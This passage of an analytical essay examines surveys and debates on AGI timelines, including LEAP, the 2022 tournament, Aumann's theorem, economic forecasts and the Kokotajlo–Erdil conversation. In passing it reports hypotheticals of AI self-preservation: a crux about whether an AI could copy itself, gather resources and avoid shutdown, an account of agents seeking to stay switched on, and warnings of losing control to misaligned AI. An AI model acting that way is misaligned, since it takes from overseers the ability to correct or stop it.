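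A bigger worry for estimates of q is that people who think the question is foolish may not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of rule-following programs and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part, calling it a waste of time. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", he wrote. If people who gave HLMI less than a 90% chance were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 28% instead of 16.5%.

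To test for this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by email. They got three more answers, none of which suggested that nonrespondents expected HLMI later. But three answers from people who replied when pressed can't tell us much about those who still didn't reply.

Grace and colleagues had a better sample but a lower response rate, 15%, even though they paid participants $50. They invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six venues, and kept the invitation vague so that people's opinions wouldn't affect whether they took part. Only 7.6% of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, but neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference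 to HLMI forecasts.

Checks like these can't detect a difference of opinion between people with similar careers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected to the questions about human extinction because he thought they promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat, so his refusal is weak evidence of how feasible he considers AGI. A survey that covers both subjects can lose people who object to the questions on one, and it then lacks their views on the other as well.

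One trait that did predict forecasts was where participants went to college. Grace and colleagues found that those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Researchers educated in Asia had also expected it earlier than North Americans in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Where someone went to college isn't evidence about AI, so the difference must have another source. It could come from different priors, readings of the question or fields of work, but it is hard to explain by better access to information, since all of these people publish at the same conferences.

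### What doubts about scaling leave open

In early 2025 the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Skeptics often cite this figure as if three quarters of experts had rejected AGI.

The question covered only one method. The hypothetical forecaster who gave current methods a 40% chance of leading to AGI would have answered "unlikely" and been counted among the 76%, even though her q was 90%.

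The 76% is also a share of respondents, not a probability. If everyone in that group gave scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI and everyone else gave it 70%, the average would be about 40%. The results also wouldn't distinguish someone who gave it 1% from someone who gave it 40%. "Current approaches" meant those of early 2025, so the success or failure of any new training method AI companies have added since wouldn't show that respondents were wrong.

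People who doubt a particular method don't necessarily expect HLMI later. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 32.5% of respondents thought that completely unknown methods might be among the biggest contributors to HLMI, and 39.6% chose neural networks. Respondents could choose several approaches, and Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between these choices and when respondents expected HLMI. With 170 respondents and 17 options, a weak correlation could have gone undetected, but a strong one, which public arguments about language models would lead us to expect, should have shown up.

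### Asking "if" and "when" separately

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. In the eighth round (Wave 8), held between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists first gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100. They then said when they would expect it, assuming it would exist by then.

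Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's main definition as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks that don't require physical work. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the human would cost to employ. A footnote uses a different standard, the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. A system could therefore meet LEAP's main definition and still fall short of HLMI because it was too expensive or couldn't do physical work.

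The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The formula q × F(t) applies with 2100 as the cutoff, so multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives an unconditional forecast.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
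| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A headline reading "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore be wrong, because the same answers imply that AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050 or not at all. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the conditional probability rises steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, that year is around 2058, about eight years after the conditional median.

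Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, 80% and 2047, which imply about a 40% chance by 2047. This agreement is more informative than it would be in a survey that asked only "when", because it covers "whether" as well.

These calculations assume that the same expert gives the median answer to both questions, which may not be true. Suppose a panel has three members. Their values of q are 30%, 80% and 100%, and their conditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%.

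| | q | By 2050, if ever | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First possible panel** | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| **Second possible panel** | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The median of the last column is 27% on the first panel and 50% on the second. The second looks more realistic because people who doubt that AGI is feasible probably also expect it later, but we would need the individual answers to be sure. For a single forecast from LEAP, 40% and 2058 are good approximations, though the true medians might differ by several points or years.

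The other complication is that the panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, not the probability that it would exist. This lets the forecasts be scored later, but the panel might not agree until years after AGI is built. Brockman and Legg already disagree about whether it has arrived. A panelist could also think that AGI is impossible and still answer 80%, if he expects his colleagues to be fooled. So the 80% probably reflects feasibility, but it also includes guesses about other people's standards.

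The remaining 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never", so the median expert's q is at least 80% under LEAP's definition. This is consistent with Müller and Bostrom's survey, where most respondents gave HLMI at least a 90% chance of arriving at some point.

Panelists also estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale by Nate Silver that ranks technologies the way the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11% to level 10, an impact comparable to the rise of humans.

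Experts give the top two levels a combined probability of 35%, though their answers about AGI imply only a little over 20% by 2040. One figure is a mean and the other comes from medians, so we can't subtract one from the other. But some experts seem to expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without first becoming AGI, so those who give AGI by 2040 a low probability may still expect AI to have a large effect.

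The institute had asked the panel the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The answers might be different now. Both surveys came before OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the panel had already underestimated progress on at least one hard coding benchmark.

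### A share of people or a probability?

A question in LEAP's first round caused more trouble. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at that date, as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the results, reported the average answers as "a 23% chance" of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

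Bouchard (2025) made two objections in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. One was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will, so on average he also expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid". Both would write 23%, though the first gives rapid progress no chance.

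Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the results as probabilities with the added words "best matching". He explained that asking people to predict the panel's judgment lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question with no objective result. After further criticism from Bouchard and a blogger called titotal, the institute rightly changed the report in December 2025. The report now gives the share of panelists that the average expert thinks will choose rapid progress. The Wave 8 question about AGI doesn't have this problem, because panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree.

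Bouchard's other objection is that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no scenario in which AI stalls. Bouchard thinks this could anchor them by suggesting that the slow scenario is the least they should expect.

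Murphy replied that "best matching" includes any outcome slower than the slow scenario, and that the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. But under Murphy's interpretation, the 28% combines people who expect AI to stall with people who expect robots in the kitchen, and these groups have very different beliefs about whether AGI is feasible with current methods.

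Bouchard goes too far in calling the slow scenario "nearly AGI or AGI outright". In that scenario, AI will rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, a description that was out of date in mathematics by the end of 2026, though the robots may still take years. We don't know whether leaving out a scenario in which progress stalls biased any panelists, because nobody has randomly assigned them to versions with and without one. Grace and colleagues used random assignment to show that the wording of their own survey mattered.

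Bouchard also cites an extreme example of how wording affects answers, from a 2023 survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. Murphy is probably right that this shows a special difficulty with very small probabilities and isn't evidence about the scenario question. But it is relevant to anyone who thinks AGI is practically impossible, because a person whose q is one in a million may well answer 1% or 5% if a survey accepts only percentages.

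### Surveys about slowing AI down

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle's November 2026 Digital Journal article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In that survey, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. The questions differ, so the results don't establish that opinion has shifted.

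Participants could also support a slowdown without expecting AGI. The most common worry in 2023 was that AI would spread false information, which 86% of participants thought deserved substantial or extreme concern, and AI can do that without matching people at other tasks.

A slowdown would affect the dates, however. If governments restricted advanced AI research, that could well count as the "major negative disruption" that Müller and Bostrom, like Grace and colleagues, told respondents to ignore. A researcher who was confident that such a slowdown was coming could still answer 2047 and be following the instructions.

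## What happens when forecasters who disagree exchange arguments

Surveys mostly record what people think before anyone has argued with them. Talking should bring two forecasters' estimates closer if they disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, but if they disagree because they started with different priors, they may talk for weeks and hardly change their estimates. Since 2022, researchers have run several studies that help distinguish these cases.

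### Aumann's theorem and its assumption

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If both follow Bayes' rule and their probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

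To prove this, let M be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. One person's private information divides M into pieces. Her answer is common knowledge, so she must give the claim the same probability, a, in every piece. Averaging over the pieces gives a again, so the prior probability of the claim given M is a. The same reasoning about the other person, whose answer is b, shows that the prior probability given M is b. If they have the same prior, a must equal b.

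Two hypothetical forecasters, Dana and Emil, both start at 50% for AGI by 2040. Dana has seen a result inside an AI company that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, so she is at 75%. Emil has watched AI agents fail in his factory, which is half as likely if AGI will arrive by then, so he is at 33%. Once they exchange probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both forecasters multiply their starting odds of 1 by 3 and by ½, which gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

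If Emil instead starts with a prior of 5%, the same exchange of evidence brings his odds to 1/19 × 1.5, a probability of about 7%, while Dana is still at 60%. They still disagree, even though they have shared everything they know and both calculated correctly.

Aumann assumed a common prior without showing that people ought to have one. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a person's prior has to be consistent with her beliefs about how she came to have it. Suppose Emil learns that he is skeptical only because his first boss was, and that Dana is optimistic only because hers was. Emil then has no reason to trust his own prior over Dana's. He can reasonably keep it only if he thinks its origin was connected to the truth in a way that the origin of Dana's was not. So people who agree about where their priors came from should have the same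 prior.

People who disagree about AI often argue about where their beliefs came from. A superforecaster can attribute her skepticism to years of scored predictions, and an AI researcher can attribute his confidence to years of building AI systems. Each may suspect that the other just absorbed the views of colleagues. Hanson's argument doesn't show who is right, but it does imply that forecasters who attribute their disagreement to different priors still need to discuss where those priors came from.

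Forecasters can also disagree more after seeing the same facts. Suppose Dana and Emil both start with a 50% probability that AGI is near, and a company releases a model that took ten times as much computing power as the last one and is somewhat better. Dana thinks such a gain is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Emil thinks it is half as likely, because he would expect a bigger gain if AGI were near. Dana moves to 67% and Emil to 33%. After five independent releases like this, she is at 97% and he is at 3%.

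Aumann's theorem allows forecasters to keep disagreeing if they interpret evidence differently, because the common prior it assumes covers how the world produces evidence as well as how likely a claim is. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in a 2016 paper that even a little uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can prevent two people from ever agreeing, however much evidence they see.

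### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their predictions about AI. Participants wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Some questions could not be scored for accuracy until as late as 2100, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

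The question about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. These are the median answers.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The "all experts" row includes specialists in nuclear war and biological threats.

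The groups differ much more about when AGI will arrive than about whether it will. AI experts gave nine times the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2030, but only about 1.2 times their probability of AGI by 2100. The formula q × F(t) separates these two disagreements, where q is the probability of AGI by 2100 and F(t) is the share of that probability that falls before year t. For 2050, that share is 27% for superforecasters (20.5 divided by 74.8) and 53% for AI experts. If the superforecasters adopted the AI experts' 87% for 2100 but kept their own timing, their forecast for 2050 would rise only from 20.5% to about 24%. That would close about an eighth of the gap between the groups' 2050 forecasts, and the rest comes from their disagreement about timing.

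Four months of discussion brought the superforecasters closer to agreement with one another, but it did not do the same for the AI experts. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers about AGI fell by 42%, while that of the AI experts' answers tripled. There were only five AI experts, so one person's change of mind could have caused much of that increase. Nine AI experts answered a separate question about the date of "advanced AI", a lower bar that included passing a two-hour Turing test. Their spread grew by 35%, while the superforecasters' shrank by 38%. At the end, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. Superforecasters and experts disagreed on most questions in the tournament, and most strongly about AI.

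When superforecasters converge, they may be learning from each other's evidence, as Aumann's theorem would lead us to expect. They may also be copying each other, especially if they can earn money by predicting one another's answers. We can't tell which happened from the spread of their forecasts alone. Both groups underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks.

The numbers are also less reliable than they look in the table. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, now defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy to the same degree. The median superforecaster gave 13%, less than the 20.5% for Bostrom's verdict by 2050. AI experts gave 20%. So rewording the question changed the forecasts by about as much as the two groups differed.

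Some superforecasters must have contradicted themselves in the follow-up. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Although the follow-up offered no rewards for accuracy and people answered it alone, forecasters who give such inconsistent answers probably don't have one settled prior that a researcher could measure.

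### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller, more intense project with 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk from AI. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

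The main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

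Six participants in the concerned group lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so even the group's small move wasn't mainly a response to the skeptics. Moving from the skeptics' final forecast to the concerned group's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. In follow-up surveys and during the project, each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

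Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's mind about the larger question. They wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, the group that became METR, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

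An invented example shows how hard it is to find a good crux. A worried forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks the answer to some test question has a 40% chance of being yes, and she would move to 26% on a yes and 16% on a no. A skeptic gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a yes, and would move to 0.55% on a yes and 0.05% on a no. A no would shrink the gap between them from 19.9 percentage points to about 16, but a yes would widen it to about 25. If we put the chance of a yes at 25%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 18.3 points, 8% smaller than before.

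If both forecasters had given the same probability of a yes on the crux, the expected gap between their forecasts wouldn't have changed. Each person's possible revised forecasts must average out to her current one, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, since otherwise she should revise it now. A crux can therefore be expected to close a gap like this only if the two sides disagree about how likely a yes is. People who expect roughly the same events before 2030 won't find a question with an answer by 2030 that settles much of their disagreement about 2100, however large it is.

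Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This is close to Aumann's reasoning, because when a trusted person changes her mind, it is evidence that she has learned something. But forecasters who follow their peers could also just be deferring to them, which would make the group's opinion look better supported than it is.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Skeptics gave a median of 30% and concerned participants 40%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 would move a forecast from 30% to 40%.

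That question changed both the deadline and the outcome, so we can't attribute all the agreement to the longer period. Someone who thinks AI will never wipe out humanity could still expect it to make people miserable. But another question held the outcome fixed. The institute asked by what year, if ever, participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

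A median of 2450 means that at least half of the skeptics who answered expected AI to become that powerful eventually. One skeptic wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". For these people, q is high even for something well beyond AGI, but they expect it to take centuries longer.

The skeptics and the concerned participants based their priors about speed on different reference classes. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of intelligent species, in which the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of large mammals. They also trusted arguments with many theoretical steps more than the skeptics did. Eight weeks of discussion can supply facts and correct mistakes, but it doesn't provide a neutral way to decide whether AI is more like past technologies or a new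 species.

The skeptics' 0.12% also reflects doubts unrelated to whether AGI is feasible. They thought even an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, and they expected society to respond better to the danger. The project recruited people because they disagreed, so it can't show how much a typical researcher would change their forecast. I think it shows that people can understand each other's arguments, spend weeks on them and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

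### A few minutes of reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried a much weaker intervention on more people. He surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, about nine statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". He then randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings and asked about the statements again.

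Three of the readings were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

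This is weak evidence that experts are stubborn. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people, about 22 per reading, reached the final part of the survey. A moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed in groups that small. It would also be unreasonable to expect a researcher to give up a view of her own field because of one excerpt.

Field found two clusters of belief in the experts' answers. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, and tend to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. Others see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. A person's answer to one of these questions helps to predict their answers to the others. Someone with such connected beliefs can dismiss a new argument about one of them by relying on the rest.

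Field suggests that many skeptics are just unfamiliar with the safety literature. Only 21% of the experts knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The skeptics in the eight-week project remained skeptical after reading the arguments at length.

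Field's only question about feasibility was whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of those surveyed, 27% agreed. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, and academics averaged 2.40. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program in which Field took part, so the difference may not hold for the profession as a whole. Because the question covers only current methods, the answers do not settle q.

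### Capabilities and effects

Forecasters can disagree about AI's future because they expect different levels of capability, or because they expect the same capabilities to affect the world differently. Researchers can separate these two causes by asking for forecasts that assume a particular level of capability.

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters exchange arguments. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. Progress was measured by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. The threshold was a two-year period with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

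| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5, so the groups had disagreed mostly about whether AI would soon be able to do such research. A superforecaster who gave both median answers could give such systems at most a 44% chance, because 44% of 18% is already 8%.

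Both groups agreed that even AI better than human researchers at month-long projects was unlikely to triple the pace of progress by 2029. They still disagreed under other assumptions. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

The two groups disagreed far more about effects. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and experts' were above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained.

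Participants' written reasons suggest that some of this disagreement was still about capabilities. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were split on that, so participants answered the same question with different AI capabilities in mind. The medians are also fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whose forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

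*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026; NBER Working Paper 35046), a much larger survey, reached a similar conclusion about the economy. It covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, much as LEAP's panelists had. They then forecast the American economy with and without assuming rapid progress.

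In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. Economists gave this an average chance of 14%. Their median forecast for economic growth around 2050 was 3.5% a year if the scenario happened, compared with 2.5% overall. The AI experts' median was 5.3%. Growth of 3.5% would be high for the United States but not unprecedented, and far below the tenfold acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu thought possible.

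*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, explains this using the reasons economists gave. Many cited the slow payoff from electrification and personal computers. Others mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. These are largely priors about how fast an economy can change, regardless of what AI can do.

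Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the disagreement came from each source. In their example, forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4% in those two cases. The forecasters' overall predictions are 4.4% and about 2.8%. They expect similar growth in each scenario, so most of that gap comes from the probabilities they give to rapid progress.

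Differences between experts accounted for about 27% of the total variance in forecasts of economic growth in 2050. Almost all of that came from different expectations about the economy within each scenario for AI progress. Different probabilities of rapid progress contributed 0.3% of the variance, or about one-ninetieth of the disagreement. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI will improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

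The conclusion seems right for economic forecasts over the next few years but less secure for 2050. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not what happens over the next twenty years. An expert who expects superintelligence in 2035 and one who expects progress to stall in 2031 could both accept the rapid scenario and still forecast very different growth rates for 2050. The calculation would count this as a disagreement about effects. It also capped growth forecasts at 10%, which reduces the contribution of people who expect explosive growth.

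Comparing two groups of economists gives some independent support, at least for 2030. In February 2026, LEAP gave a shorter version of the survey to its own panel. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Yet LEAP's economists expected slightly less growth in 2030 under rapid progress, with a median forecast of 3.0% compared with 3.3% in the main survey.

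### Doubt within people and between them

Discussion can remove only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among forecasters. The rest is each forecaster's own doubt. LEAP's panelists each gave low, central and high forecasts for growth, so we can estimate the size of each part.

For 2030, the panel's 231 experts had a median central forecast of 2.7%, and the middle half of them had central forecasts between 2.2% and 3.1%. Each expert also gave low and high forecasts, which should contain the truth 80% of the time. The medians of these were 0.6% and 5.1%. If individual forecasts and the spread of central forecasts are both roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation of a typical expert's own forecast is 4.5/2.56, or about 1.8 points, and the standard deviation across experts is 0.9/1.35, or about 0.7 points. Individual uncertainty then makes up 87% of the total variance, which is the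 sum of the squares of these two figures. The same rough calculation for 2050 gives 54%.

| Forecast by experts | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030, LEAP (rough estimate) | 87% | 13% |
| Growth in 2050, LEAP (rough estimate) | 54% | 46% |
| Growth in 2030, Karger and colleagues | 84% | 16% |
| Growth in 2050, Karger and colleagues | 73% | 27% |
| Share of adults in the labor force in 2050, Karger and colleagues | 48% | 52% |

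The LEAP figures are less exact than the others because they come from medians rather than from each expert's answers. But in both surveys, experts seem to disagree relatively little about 2030 and much more about 2050. Even if exchanging arguments brought all of LEAP's experts to the same central forecast for 2030, most of the uncertainty would remain.

These are forecasts of the economy, and the split could be different for AGI. If one forecaster has q = 1 and another has q = 0, neither has any doubt about whether AGI will ever come, so all the variation between them would be disagreement.

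### Kokotajlo and Erdil

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November 2026 conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. The two forecasters are on opposite sides of the argument about an intelligence explosion.

Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop driven by better software alone that might bring ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of this over the next three years at 10% to 20%, and estimated that Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Erdil's number was low because he thought the existing evidence isn't enough to justify high confidence. But that reasoning only leads to a low number if the prior is low. Kokotajlo could agree with him about the evidence and still reach a higher number by starting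 from a higher prior.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and if not then, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot, though he was less sure of that. Faster progress would soon remove the weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for enormous amounts of data. When Patel suggested that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected this, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI *unless* they substantially slowed the AI companies down.

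Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree about the first step and still be this far apart. If both gave an 80% chance that AI research would be fully automated by late 2029, Kokotajlo would reach 56% by giving a 70% chance that automation leads to an explosion, and Erdil would reach 16% by giving a 20% chance. The 80%, 70% and 20% are made up, but in his explanation Erdil does direct much of his doubt at the loop itself.

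In his introduction, Patel describes the forecasts in slightly different terms. He says Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's "next three years" runs to late 2029, so his figure for the earlier deadline should be a little lower. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed much more than he thought they would. Both considered the difference in their probabilities modest and thought that even the lower one warranted a serious plan.

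Neither of them doubts that AGI is feasible. Patel gives 2040 as Erdil's median date for full automation. In his earlier interview with Patel, Erdil put AGI three decades away, so his timeline seems to have shortened by a decade or more, if the two targets are comparable. He may have changed his forecast because of events rather than arguments, as the concerned participants did in 2023.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's probability from 20% to 50%, while raising it from 10% to 50% would require a ratio of 9. If a company fully automated its research in 2027, the next few months could provide evidence of about that strength for either view, because Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up dramatically soon after such automation and Erdil mostly doesn't.

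## Which forecasters have predicted AI progress best

Debate hasn't settled disagreements like Kokotajlo and Erdil's, but checking forecasts against events might. Many forecasts about AI's abilities can now be checked. Superforecasters have mostly done worst because they expected too little progress. AI specialists have done better, though they usually underestimated progress too. Few of these forecasts were about AGI itself, so it is harder to say whether the results should change anyone's forecast of AGI.

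### Always twenty years away

The main exceptions are old predictions of AGI whose dates have passed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range and the median expert's prediction if a source reported many experts' opinions.

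Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had similar timelines. These figures give some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala thought experts did no better mainly because they lacked feedback, since someone who predicts AI in twenty years may not learn for twenty years that the prediction was wrong.

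Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" roughly meant relying on an expert's intuition. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by group.

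| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups do seem to differ. The difference doesn't show which group knows more, because people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it. AGI researchers would therefore probably give early dates even if they had learned nothing about timing from their work.

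The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2070 could not have been proved wrong by 2012, so the predictions that had failed by then were bound to be short-range. People who publish predictions may also not be typical of their field. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of the computer scientists he asked didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted his whole survey as one prediction.

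### The 2022 tournament

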